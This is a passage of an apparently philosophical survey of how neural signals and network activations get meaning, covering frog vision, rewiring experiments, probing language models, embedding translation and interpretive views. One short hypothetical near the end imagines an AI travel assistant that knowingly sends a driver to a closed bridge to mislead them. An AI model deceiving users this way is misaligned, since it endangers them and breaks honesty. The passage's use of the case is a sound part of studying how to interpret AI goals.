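Rosa Cao (2012) questioned whether a single neuron can be the right kind of reader. She argued that a reader must be able to gain something from its environment by acting on the signal, and must have some flexibility in how it responds. A single neuron barely meets either requirement, since it fires when its inputs reach a threshold and does not interact with flies. Cao concluded that signals between single neurons have little or no content about the outside world, and that such content requires a reader on the scale of the whole organism. On her view, if the spikes mean "food", they mean it to the frog and not to the next cell. Edwards, by contrast, holds that individual cells have a meaning of their own.

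### Whether use can settle on one meaning

Fodor thought the disagreement over the frog revealed a flaw in the whole approach. In the ponds where frogs evolved, small dark moving things were mostly flies, so frogs that prospered by eating flies also prospered by eating small dark moving things. Natural selection would have favored the same frogs under either description of what they ate, so it can't make one description the right one.

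One reply draws on a toy that the philosopher Elliott Sober described, in which balls of different sizes fall through layers with smaller and smaller holes. Only the smallest balls, which all happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy has selected green balls, but it selected them for being small, because their size is what let them through. Similarly, a fly's being food matters more to a frog than its being a fly, since a beetle that fed frogs equally well would have helped them survive just as much.

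Sober's distinction counts against reading the cell's firing as "fly", but it doesn't decide between "food" and "small dark moving thing". Darkness and movement made the cell fire, nourishment made the strike worthwhile, and selection depended on both. Neander's theory covers errors in the retina's detection of the object, while Millikan's covers strikes at things that aren't food.

The frog's signal may instead have no content as precise as an English word. Nothing in the frog, as described so far, treats a nourishing dark speck differently from any other dark speck. If an animal learned to refuse bad-tasting prey, it would have downstream mechanisms sensitive to the difference, and that would be a reason to attribute more precise content to its signals. Use would then narrow down the meaning only as far as the animal's own behavior makes distinctions. This is less than Fodor demanded, but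 the content would still be definite enough for some strikes to be mistakes.

### Changing the source of a signal

The theories all predict that if surgery changes where a signal comes from but leaves the cells that receive it unchanged, the animal should go on responding as though nothing had changed. *Actionability and Simulation* (Feldman, 2016) explains that what a sensory spike conveys depends mostly on which cell sent it and which cells receive it, because all spikes have the same size and duration, and neurons fire too slowly to send a coded description of what they have detected.

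The neurobiologist Roger Sperry tested this on frogs and described the results in 1957. Cut optic nerves grow back in fish and amphibians. In one experiment, he cut the nerves where they cross and rejoined them so that each eye grew connections to the wrong side of the brain. When a fly moved on the frog's left, the frog struck at the corresponding point on its right. In other operations he rotated the eye in its socket, which inverted the frog's responses to match. The frogs never learned to correct either error. Leon Stone at Yale and George Szekely in Hungary rotated the eyes of embryos, before the eyes had begun to work, and the animals' vision was still inverted.

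Touch gave similar results. Sperry's colleague Nancy Miner cut a flap of skin from the trunk of a tadpole, turned it 180 degrees and put it back. When she tickled the graft on the grown frog's back, the frog scratched its belly. Sperry inferred that nerve fibers carry chemical labels that depend on where in the retina or skin they begin, and that these labels guide them to matching cells in the brain.

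A scientist could fit a new decoder to a frog with a rotated eye and read off the fly's true position. Like the person in prism glasses, the frog misses even though its signals carry as much information about position as before. If decoding fixed the meaning, the spikes would now mean the fly's actual position, and the error would have to lie elsewhere. A use theorist can say that the spikes are false because they still mean the position where strikes in response to them used to succeed. Baker and colleagues leave room for another description, which they call misuse, in which the system acts wrongly on sound information. The miss alone doesn't decide between these descriptions, but it does show that a scientist can decode the fly's true position from signals that lead the frog to strike in the wrong place.

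Experiments on ferrets gave a very different result. Neuroscientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology redirected fibers from the retinas of newborn ferrets to the part of the thalamus that normally passes sound signals to the auditory cortex. Cells in the auditory cortex came to respond to light and formed a map of the visual field. In a 2000 study, the group tested what these signals meant to the animals. They rewired one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to respond one way to lights and another way to sounds, using lights that the normal side processed. They then showed lights in a part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway served.

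The ferrets responded as they did to lights rather than to sounds. They could also use the rewired pathway to distinguish striped patterns, though it resolved less detail than normal vision.

If a signal's place in the brain's normal wiring fixed its meaning, activity in the ferrets' auditory cortex should have meant sound. A use theory can account for the ferrets only if use includes how downstream regions come to respond to the signal as the animal develops. These ferrets grew up with visual input in their auditory cortex, so those regions had time to adjust. They plausibly did, but the behavioral test didn't measure this. Early surgery can't be the whole explanation, because the frogs operated on as embryos did not adjust. Where the input is sent also makes some difference. In later work on fear conditioning at the same institute, routing visual input through the auditory pathway changed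 how animals learned about a visual cue.

### A later layer as a reader

An engineer could imitate both experiments in an image classifier. Shuffling the units of one layer while holding the later layers fixed would ruin the output, much as rotating the eye ruined the frog's aim. Retraining the later layers would let them adjust, as the ferrets' brains apparently did. A later layer is a reader in the minimal sense that it receives activations and computes something from them, but it is harder to say whether it responds to them as signals about flies.

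Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns that question into a set of tests. She splits a network at a chosen layer into an upstream part, which produces the activations, and a downstream part, which turns them into an output. The activations represent a property of the input if they meet three criteria:

1. **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
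2. **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

A probe can test whether activations carry information about a property. Its average cross-entropy loss on new examples, in bits, is at least as large as the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. Subtracting this loss from the initial uncertainty gives a lower bound on the information the activations carry. If half the words in a test are nouns, the initial uncertainty about whether a word is a noun is 1 bit, so a probe loss of 0.3 bits means the activations carry at least 0.7 bits. Testing whether the network uses the information requires an intervention, such as erasing the information and checking whether the output gets worse.

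Harding illustrates misrepresentation with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes BERT's activation so that probes classify the word as a noun, leaving the rest unchanged. If BERT now classifies the sentence as grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word. The error is in the network, not just in the probe, because correcting it improves the network's output.

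Nobody knows how the later layers extract information about nouns, or whether they treat it separately from everything else. Harding therefore uses probes as proxies for the later layers. The probes must be accurate but no more powerful than those layers, so if the layers can compute only weighted sums, the probes must be linear too. An intervention counts only if it affects every suitable probe in the intended way. Harding regards the choice of suitable probes as an open problem. Until someone solves it, part of the evidence about what the later layers do comes from probes that scientists built.

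Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts most of this but objects on two points. Harding ties representation to a particular task, but Yetman replies that an internal state should help to explain behavior across many tasks, as a map of Toronto explains how its owner gets between any two points in the city. He instead requires that the state carry information about something, that the system be able to exploit this information, that doing so enable reliable behavior related to that thing, and that the state play a causal role in the behavior. He also quotes a later requirement from Cao that changing the state should change behavior in ways that make sense given its supposed content. For example, an edit from "verb" to "noun" should make BERT treat the word as a noun, and garbled output would not be good evidence.

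Yetman also objects to the misrepresentation criterion. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, and a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that has every side street wrong. So accurate representation doesn't guarantee success, and a user can succeed with an inaccurate one. This is a good argument against inferring misrepresentation from failure alone, but a weaker one against Harding's criterion, which requires only that error be possible. The second map meets that criterion because its side streets are wrong whether or not anyone drives on them.

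### Whether training gives activations a function

Neither set of conditions specifies what makes one content the right one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the vehicle, the internal state that has the causal effects, from its content, and ask what makes a given vehicle represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Teleosemantics appeals to natural selection to explain what a frog's internal states represent, and training is the obvious substitute for a network.

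In the usual training method, a program compares the network's output with a target, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Over millions of repetitions, this preserves whatever internal states help reduce the error. Harding notes that the task is easier to specify than in biology because engineers write down the objective. They can also often consult the training data, while no comparable record exists of what a frog's ancestors ate.

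The indeterminacy problem still arises. Suppose every training photograph of a fly shows the fly on a green leaf. An activation that responds to green leaves then reduces the error just as well as one that responds to flies. A researcher can test which one the network responds to now by showing it a photograph of a fly on a white plate. But if the activation responds to the leaf, it is still unclear whether it correctly signals "leaf" or wrongly signals "fly" whenever an empty leaf appears. Neander's approach favors "leaf", because that is what the earlier layers learned to detect, while Millikan's favors "fly", because the later layers reduced the error only when a fly was there.

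Language models complicate matters further because their initial training rewards predicting the next word of a text. If many of the texts repeat a popular falsehood, training rewards an activation that leads the model to repeat it. The activation's function might therefore concern what people write rather than how things are. Williams and colleagues list this as an open question, and Yetman stays neutral on it. Developers then usually train the model again with a different objective, and a model can also pick up a new task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Harding doubts that learning from a prompt clearly counts as a source of function.

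A theory based on history also has the awkward consequence that two identical networks can differ in content. If an engineer trained one network and a random number generator produced the same weights for another by chance, the two would respond identically to every input and intervention. On a strictly historical theory, only the trained network's activations have content. Yetman's conditions don't mention history, so both networks' activations would qualify. No experiment on the networks themselves could show whether the second network's activations have content, so a researcher who relies on interventions is in practice assigning content by present use.

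### A stake in being right

A frog that keeps striking at paper dots will starve, but nothing comparable happens to a network that mislabels a leaf. Some conclude that the network's activations can't really be wrong. Feldman bases meaning on action and evolutionary fitness, and he considers it a metaphor to say that machines act. Cao requires that a reader gain something from its environment, which suggests the same conclusion. A later layer gains nothing when the output is right, and after training ends, an error usually doesn't even change the layer's weights.

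According to this objection, a network is like a thermometer. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* notes that a thermometer, unlike a rock, has the function of representing temperature, and raises the question of whether it represents temperature in itself or only for someone. Engineers choose a network's objective, so the standard for judging an output wrong may be theirs, not the network's.

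The comparison with a thermometer is less convincing for activations in the middle of the network. An engineer decides that the output should indicate whether there is a fly, but typically nobody decides what a unit in the fifth layer should respond to. Training determines that through the unit's effect on the error. Selective breeding is a closer parallel, because the signals from a dog's nose guide the dog even though a breeder decides which dogs have puppies.

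Something can have a function without having a stake in performing it. A heart valve can fail at its job although nothing matters to the valve. If error requires only a function, training may be enough to supply one. If error requires that something go badly for the reader itself, most current networks don't qualify, and neither does any single cell in the frog. The frog as a whole would qualify, because it goes hungry when it misses its prey.

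## The view that relations among signals fix meaning

The third answer, the structural view, is that a signal gets its meaning from its relations to other signals, rather than from its downstream use. Suppose someone erased every station name from a map of the London Underground. A Londoner could restore most of the names from the shape of the network alone. On this view, signals are like the dots on that map. One cell's spikes mean nothing by themselves, but the pattern of relations among many cells can match a pattern in the world, and that match gives each signal its content. Nothing inside the animal has to look up what a signal stands for, so the view seems not to need a homunculus.

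### A map from cells that fire together

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when a rat is in a particular patch of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. A scientist who has tracked the rat and mapped the fields can decode its position from new spikes, but the rest of the rat's brain, like the frog's, has only the spikes. In *Cell Groups Reveal Structure of Stimulus Space*, Curto and Itskov (2008) asked how much anyone could learn about the surroundings from the spikes alone.

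They started by finding which cells fire together within a quarter of a second. If two cells do, their fields very probably overlap. Suppose cells 1 and 2 sometimes fire together, as do 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1, but 1 never fires with 3, nor 2 with 4. If the four fields cover everywhere the rat can go, they must form a loop around a hole, such as a pillar the rat has to walk around. This inference relies on a result in topology, which *Two's company, three (or more) is a simplex* identifies as the nerve theorem. The theorem guarantees that the pattern of overlaps has the same holes as the environment if each field is convex, meaning it has no dents.

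Curto and Itskov tested the method on simulated rats wandering through boxes with zero to four holes, each covered by 70 place fields. The method was right in nearly every trial when the spikes had little noise, and in more than half when a tenth of each cell's spikes fell outside its field. When they mixed cells from different boxes, the pattern did not fit any flat surface, so a reader could in principle detect that the signals did not represent a single place.

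They also recovered distances. Two groups of cells count as neighbors if they differ by only one cell, and the distance between any two groups is the length of the shortest chain of neighbors connecting them. With 90 cells, the average error was 3.6 percent of the length of the box's side. The spikes gave the box's shape but not its scale or orientation, so the researchers had to line up the resulting map with the box before comparing the two.

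The method also assumes that the cells have place fields of roughly similar size. In a real hippocampus, overlapping fields only partly explain why cells fire together. *A manifold neural population code for space in hippocampal coactivity dynamics* subtracted the firing that each cell's place field predicted, and the remaining correlations between cells still resembled the original ones. Curto and Itskov leave open whether the brain uses these relations at all, but they suggest a test. If the brain builds its map only from groups of cells that fire together, the animal should overestimate distances wherever place fields are unusually dense.

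### Space from movement

Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is There Something Out There?*, assumed even less. They imagined a program that sends commands to an unknown body and receives unlabeled signals in return, and asked whether it could work out how many dimensions physical space has.

The program compares two kinds of change in its signals. Some follow from its own commands, and others occur when the surroundings move while its commands stay fixed. If all the lamps in a room shift to the left, the program can cancel the effect by moving the head left by the same amount. It can't cancel the movement of a single lamp in this way, and no movement of the lamps has quite the same effect as closing one eye. The changes common to both kinds are those produced when the body and surroundings move rigidly relative to each other.

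A companion paper, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, applied the idea to a simulated rat's head with two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers, surrounded by nine lights. The researchers scrambled the 90 sensor readings into 300 numbers and scrambled the motor commands as well. When the program moved the head and the lights stayed still, its signals could change in 14 independent ways. When the lights moved and the commands stayed fixed, they could change in 27 ways, three for each light. Together the two sets covered only 35 independent ways of changing, so the number they had in common was

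14 + 27 − 35 = 6

A rigid object in three dimensions can move in six independent ways, by sliding along three axes and turning about three. In two dimensions, the number would be three. The program could also find the commands that moved the simulated head as a rigid unit in these six ways.

Scrambling the sensors in any reversible way changes every number the program receives, but it doesn't change which movements of the body and the lights cancel out, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's labels. It does depend on how the researchers set up the program's experience, with one period when the lights stayed still and another when the program's own commands didn't change. The relations also connect actions to sensations, which is close to what the neuroscientist Romain Brette requires of any internal model.

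### Interpreting the input

The homunculus regress begins with an internal state that needs an interpreter. Lőrincz (2004) reverses the roles in *Intelligent Encoding and Economical Communication in the Visual Stream*, where the internal state interprets the input by reconstructing it.

In his model, an internal state h passes through a set of weights Q to produce a guess at the input, Qh. The network subtracts this guess from the real input x and uses the error to correct h. In the simplest case, h, Q and x are single numbers. Suppose Q is 2, x is 10, and the network adds a quarter of the error to h at every step. If h starts at 3, the guess is 6 and the error is 4, so h rises to 4. The next guess is 8 and the error is 2, so h rises to 4.5. The process converges to h = 5, where the guess equals the input. Each interpretation leads to another, as in the regress, but here they form a loop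 and converge, and each step is only arithmetic.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas doubted that a brain would rebuild an input it already had. Lőrincz's simulations suggest that one reason to do so is to fill in missing parts of the input. His networks learned to break images into horizontal and vertical bars, and a higher network helped restore pixels or larger pieces that were missing from an image.

This stops the regress but leaves the question of content mostly unanswered. The input is itself a signal, so a fly and a paper dot that cast the same image produce the same reconstruction. Many internal states also reconstruct an input equally well. In the example, a network with Q = 1 would settle at h = 10 and reproduce the same input.

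Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004 as a theory of consciousness, identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects within a system. This structure consists of how each group of the system's units constrains the system's own past and future states. Under the theory, the structure is also the meaning of the experience, so the meaning is intrinsic and would be the same in a dream. The theory assigns no such meaning to a network whose activations only flow forward from input to output, however well a probe can read them. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) contrasts a string of bits, which can mean different things under different decoders, with a person's experience of a red square, which is not also an experience of a green triangle. Relations inside the brain may rule out the second reading. Both arguments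 start from conscious experience, so they give little support to the claim that an ordinary image classifier's activations have meaning.

### What counts as a world model

Researchers who study networks often express the structural view by saying that a network has a "world model". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the phrase a formal definition, using a robot vacuum cleaner as an example. The world w is the real living room, and a camera, α, turns it into an image. The first layers of the network, f₁, turn the image into activations. The activations contain a world model if a function g can read from them the robot's place on a floor plan, so that

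g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

Here φ maps the real room directly to the floor plan. Both routes must give at least approximately the same answer.

The definition would be empty if any functions were allowed, because a researcher could choose g at random and define φ as whatever came out. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to be simple. The function g could be linear, as in a linear probe. They suggest that φ be something a person can describe, and admit that this is vague.

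Further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. This is harder to satisfy than it sounds, because even counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear model of geography. A world model is *emergent* only if no simple function could read it from the output, since a network trained to report a robot's position must contain that position somewhere. It is *causal* if it helps determine some aspect of what the network does. In one network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, a neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and researchers could make the generated text positive or negative by fixing that neuron's value. A lookup table could predict every position in a game of tic-tac-toe without modeling the game, so accurate behavior is not enough to establish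 a world model. A network trained on moves from the board game Othello is a better-known candidate for a world model.

The definition has two gaps as an account of content. First, it depends on the scientist's categories from the start, because a person chooses the floor plan and judges whether φ is simple. Second, when the two routes give different answers, the definition treats this as a poor fit, with no way to tell whether the network made a mistake or the researcher picked the wrong model. The second gap is serious because, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues, any theory of representation has to account for error.

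### Translating between models without a dictionary

The most striking support for the structural view comes from matching one system's signals to another's. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Two models usually give the same text unrelated lists. Researchers can learn to translate between the models from pairs of embeddings of the same text. But if relations among signals are enough to fix meaning, it should be possible to learn the translation without such pairs.

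Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this with a method called vec2vec. They took a million texts embedded by one model and a different million embedded by another. They then trained a translator to meet three main demands:

- a second network should be unable to tell translated embeddings from real ones;
- translating an embedding there and back should return the original;
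- texts that were similar before translation should be similar afterwards.

The test was whether the candidate nearest to each translated embedding, out of 8,192 in the target space, encoded the same text. For translations between models built on different base networks, it did 82 to 100 percent of the time. Without translation, performance was at chance.

The method has limits. Training was unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several runs. When they tested one pair of models with only 10,000 embeddings from one of the two, accuracy fell to 1 percent. The translators were trained on search questions and Wikipedia passages. On medical records, their accuracy between models with different base networks ranged from 1 to 60 percent. Accuracy in translating to and from CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, ranged from 0 to 72 percent.

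Two later experiments used a simpler kind of translation, which only rotates or reflects one cloud of points until it fits another. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, trained pairs of image classifiers separately, then joined the early layers of one to the later layers of the other. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, matched brain scans of eight people who had looked at different photographs. They tested the match on 515 photographs that everyone had seen, by trying to pick out the right one from another person's responses.

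| Spaces matched | Accuracy without pairs | Accuracy with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers of handwritten digits | 96.6% | 96.8% |
| Classifiers of 10 kinds of object | 72.8% | 73.5% |
| Classifiers of 100 kinds of object | 31.2% | 34.5% |
| Brain scans of two people | 78% | 88% |

The joined classifiers are especially informative because the second network's later layers act on the translated activations. The brain result rose to 82 percent when the researchers fitted all eight people into one shared space. But they processed everyone's scans with the same type of encoder, and they say its contribution to the match still needs to be isolated.

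One explanation for these matches is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the evidence came from how researchers measured similarity. Wider networks score higher on some measures even when their activations are unrelated. Deeper networks also score higher when researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers, because two 12-layer networks offer 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks offer 2,304. After correcting for both effects, Gröger and colleagues found that models still agreed about which items are close neighbors, but found little evidence of convergence in the overall layout. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply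 in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction for picking the best layers could itself have removed the evidence, so the question is open.

### Eight cells in a ring

Two structures may match in more than one way, even if they match exactly. Each head-direction cell fires when an animal faces a particular direction, wherever the animal is. Imagine eight of these cells, A to H, one for each of the main compass directions. As the animal turns, A sometimes fires together with B and with H, B with A and with C, and so on around a ring. An observer who sees only the spikes tries to label each cell with a direction.

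There are 8 × 7 × 6 × … × 1 = 40,320 ways to assign eight labels. A labeling fits if cells that fire together get neighboring directions. The observer can give A any of the eight directions, and B must then get one of the two directions next to it. After that, every other label is forced. So 8 × 2 = 16 labelings fit:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One labeling | N | NE | E | SE | S | SW | W | NW |
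| The same, rotated | E | SE | S | SW | W | NW | N | NE |
| The same, mirrored | N | NW | W | SW | S | SE | E | NE |

More recordings of the same kind would not narrow down the 16 labelings, because all of them predict the same cells firing together. The relations among cells therefore cannot determine on their own which cell means north, but they do provide most of the information needed. Picking one labeling out of 40,320 takes 15.3 bits and picking one out of 16 takes 4, so the relations supply 11.3 bits.

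A much older objection goes further. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world and nothing about the nature of the things in it. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this leaves us knowing almost nothing, because any large enough collection can be arranged to have a given structure. For example, the eight planets form a ring when listed alphabetically with the last joined to the first. The eight cells match this ring of planets as well as they match the compass. If any relation counts, the cells' structure shows only that the world contains at least eight things. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

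Anyone giving a structural account therefore has to specify which relations count. For the cells, a natural choice is the order in which a turning head passes through the directions, and this choice excludes the planets. Li and colleagues require simple functions for a similar reason. But even with a sensible choice, the 16 labelings remain.

### Breaking the tie

One reply is that real structures are seldom as regular as a ring. For example, an animal that lives on a hillside might face uphill more than any other way. The busiest cell must then be the one for uphill, which leaves two possible labelings, mirror images of each other. If the animal's second most common direction is toward its burrow, off to one side, only one labeling fits. Narayanaswamy and colleagues suggest that their method works for the same reason, and that it works better when the spaces have less symmetry. On more complex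 spaces, the method often still needed a few known pairs, called anchors.

An observer can find the right labeling this way only by knowing how often the animal faces uphill, which can't be learned from the spikes. In the translation experiments, the comparison is with the second model. Jha and colleagues could recover some of the content of private emails from the emails' translated embeddings, but only because they could feed texts they chose into the second model. If nobody could do that for either model, even a perfect translation would only map one set of uninterpreted embeddings onto another.

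A structuralist can answer that the match determines the content whether or not anyone checks it. But then a change in the match should change the content. If the animal moved to a hillside where it mostly faced downhill, the best-fitting labels would reverse, so the cell for uphill would come to mean downhill even though it still fired when the animal faced uphill.

The other reply is to connect the ring to something outside it. If activity passes from A to B to C whenever the animal's muscles turn it clockwise, that rules out the eight mirror-image labelings. If A also receives a signal from the eyes whenever a landmark to the north is straight ahead, only one of the other eight remains. The first connection supplies 1 of the missing 4 bits, and the second supplies the other 3. Real head-direction cells have a connection of the second kind. Jeffrey Taube and colleagues reported in 1990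 that when they moved a white card around the wall of a rat's enclosure, the cells' preferred directions turned by about the same amount.

The surgical experiments on frogs also suggest that anchors matter. Rotating a frog's eye left the relations among its retinal signals intact but spoiled its aim. The prism glasses that Baker and colleagues describe likewise keep the image's internal layout but put it out of line with the hands. The rewired ferrets fit the structural view better, since the signals reaching their auditory cortex had the structure of visual signals. But the ferrets had grown up moving about and seeing the results, so their signals had anchors as well as structure.

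## The view that the scientist supplies the meaning

A landmark can determine which head-direction cell corresponds to north, but the word "north" still comes from the person who labels the recording. The fourth answer is that all such labels come from the scientist. On this view, an animal or a network contains physical states with causes and effects, and an observer supplies their meaning. Some who hold this view consider the labels harmless and still talk about representation. Others think the labels have misled neuroscientists, who should stop describing the brain as reading codes.

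### One circuit, two computations

In a 1990 lecture, "Is the Brain a Digital Computer?", the philosopher John Searle argued that nothing is a symbol until someone treats it as one. Physics describes voltages and masses, and no one can find a "0" or a "1" among them by measurement. He concluded that a device computes only relative to an observer who assigns symbols to its states.

Take a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high.

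| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Two engineers can disagree about what the circuit computes without anything in the circuit making either of them wrong. One who reads a high voltage as 1 will say that it computes AND, because the output is 1 only if both inputs are, while one who reads a high voltage as 0 will say that it computes OR, because the output is 1 if at least one input is.

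Searle used this point against Dennett's method of splitting the inner observer into ever simpler parts. If the simplest parts only switch between 0 and 1, someone still has to read their states as 0 and 1, so the theory still needs a homunculus. The objection works against a theory whose lowest level consists of symbols, but not against one that ends in nerve cells adding currents, although that theory leaves open what the currents are about.

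Searle also suggested that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of the wall's molecules must match the program's structure. If he was right, any label could be applied to anything. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a program also specifies what would happen if the input were different, which a pattern picked out of a wall afterwards does not do. Searle allowed that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but insisted that what counts as a symbol would still depend on an observer.

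The circuit supports both men's views. As Searle says, it can be read as computing AND or OR, but the choice is limited. Even an engineer who labels each of the three wires separately has only eight possible labelings. In each, one row of the truth table has a different output from the other three. No labeling makes the circuit compute "exactly one input is 1", because that function outputs 1 in two rows and 0 in the other two.

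Searle exempted conscious minds from the argument. He held that a thirsty person really wants to drink, whatever an observer says, but that a gardener who calls a lawn thirsty is speaking figuratively. By that standard, it is also figurative to say that a single cell's spikes or a network's activations mean something.

### The intentional stance

Dennett thought people do not have a more genuine kind of meaning than a machine can have. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle predict its moves from its electronics or its code, but it is far easier to assume that the program wants to win, knows the position and will choose a good move. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and held that anything whose behavior can be predicted this way, reliably and in detail, has beliefs and goals in the only sense there is.

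In a 1987 example, Dennett imagined scientists rescuing the last frogs of a fly-eating species and keeping them in a zoo with no flies, where keepers launch food pellets past them. The frogs strike at the pellets and thrive. At first it seems natural to say that their cells mistake pellets for flies, and after some generations, that the cells detect pellets. Dennett thought no hidden fact determines the day the meaning changed. Millikan's label, "food", would still apply in the zoo, but Dennett would take that to show only that the label is more convenient.

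An observer chooses whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it works depends on the system being observed. Dennett imagined someone explaining that a lectern stays put because it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to remain there. This explanation doesn't help us predict anything we didn't already know. But without talking about goals, an observer can't predict the chess program's next move in any reasonable time.

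### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan applies a similar idea to the theories that neuroscientists write. To reach for a cup, a person's brain needs the direction and distance from the hand to the cup. One theory of reaching, by Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise, has the brain subtract the hand's position from the target's. Suppose the cup is 30 centimeters to the right of the shoulder and 40 in front of it, and the hand is 10 to the right and 25 in front:

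(30, 40) − (10, 25) = (20, 15)

Suppose a circuit subtracts the hand's position from the cup's, and the result is that the hand must move 20 centimeters to the right and 15 forward. According to Egan, the theory proper consists of the mathematical function, the steps that compute it, and the cells that carry out those steps. "Hand" and "cup" belong to what she calls a gloss, which scientists add to explain how computing the function helps a person pick things up. If the same circuit were connected to a different body, it would still subtract vectors, but it might do a different job, and scientists would gloss it differently.

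Searle's objection applies here as well, because firing rates aren't numbers. A theorist needs a rule that pairs the circuit's states with numbers, and Egan includes such a rule, an interpretation function, in her account of computation. But most rules don't give correct subtractions. If one rule gives 30 − 10 = 20, doubling every number still gives a correct subtraction, 60 − 20 = 40, but squaring every number does not, since 900 − 100 is 800 and the square of 20 is 400.

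On Egan's view, whether a signal is in error also depends on the gloss. Shea disagrees because he thinks a signal's correctness helps explain the animal's success. Egan can reply that the circuit's arithmetic and its connections to the arm already explain how the hand reaches the cup, and that the gloss is needed to explain why reaching it counts as success.

### What rules a label out

A label such as "ripe" or "fly" also works as an interpretation function, because it pairs each state of a signal with a condition in the world. The researcher proposes the pairing, and the evidence may count against it. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) sort that evidence into four kinds in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. They call the feature of interest s, the neural response r, and all other features n.

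- **Sensitivity** is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes, I(s;r)/H(s), where I is mutual information and H is uncertainty in bits.
- **Specificity** is high when the feature accounts for most of the variation in the response.
- **Invariance** is high when the response carries little information about other features once the feature of interest is held fixed.
- **Functionality** means that the response makes information about the feature available to later processing.

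Their example is a search for the cells that represent whether an apple is ripe. An experimenter shows someone 50 ripe red apples and 50 unripe green ones, and a cell fires only at the red apples. There is 1 bit of uncertainty about ripeness and the cell's firing removes all of it, so the cell's sensitivity to ripeness is 1. The experimenter then switches to a variety in which color and ripeness are unrelated, with 25 apples of each combination. The cell now fires at 25 ripe apples and 25 unripe ones, so its sensitivity to ripeness falls to 0. Its sensitivity to redness is 1 in both tests, so "red" is a better label for the cell than "ripe".

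Functionality rules out activity that is sensitive to ripeness but doesn't help anyone recognize it. For example, activity might spill over into a brain area that has no part in judging apples, or an area might monitor the person's own decision to eat. Functionality also has to distinguish "ripe" from "unripe", because swapping these labels, like swapping "fly" and "leaf", leaves the other three, statistical measures unchanged. Stimulating the cells and seeing whether the person eats more or fewer apples could help to separate the two labelings.

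So not every label will do. But an experiment can reject a label only if its design distinguishes that label from others, and Pohl and colleagues warn that leaving out a relevant feature can mislead. Some labels may also apply equally well in every case that anyone could test. "Red" and "reflecting mainly long wavelengths" come close to this for apples in daylight. Egan holds that the choice of label depends on what the scientist wants to explain, and this is most convincing for the labels that testing can't separate.

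### Beliefs and goals in a network

Chalmers returned to these questions in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Much research on networks looks for concepts, such as a direction in a language model's activations that corresponds to Paris. Chalmers wants to know the model's attitudes to whole propositions, for example whether it believes that Paris is in France or has the goal of finishing a task. Activity along the "Paris" direction doesn't reveal these attitudes, because the model might be accepting a sentence about Paris, rejecting it or merely processing it. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of what a system believes, wants and considers likely.

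In the 1970s, Donald Davidson and David Lewis posed the corresponding problem for people, which they called radical interpretation. Lewis asked how an interpreter who knew every physical fact about a person could work out what the person believes and wants. Nobody has known that much about a person, but a researcher with access to a network's weights comes close to knowing it about the network.

Even with all the facts, the right interpretation isn't obvious, because different pairs of beliefs and goals can explain the same action. Suppose an AI travel assistant directs a driver to a closed bridge. It may believe the bridge is open and be trying to help, or believe it is closed and be trying to mislead. Davidson and Lewis narrowed the choice by requiring that an interpretation make the subject broadly rational and mostly right about its surroundings. The interpreter supplies that requirement,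 but can then check the resulting interpretation against further evidence. If the assistant gives correct directions whenever it has an up-to-date map, that supports the interpretation that it was trying to help. If its activations contain the information that the bridge is closed, and that information helps produce the bad directions, that counts against it.

Chalmers's project does not require a network to be conscious or to have beliefs in the full human sense. Someone who thinks all such ascriptions come from the observer can still want the record, for the same reason that a chess player wants to know what the program is doing.

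### Details that the spikes leave out

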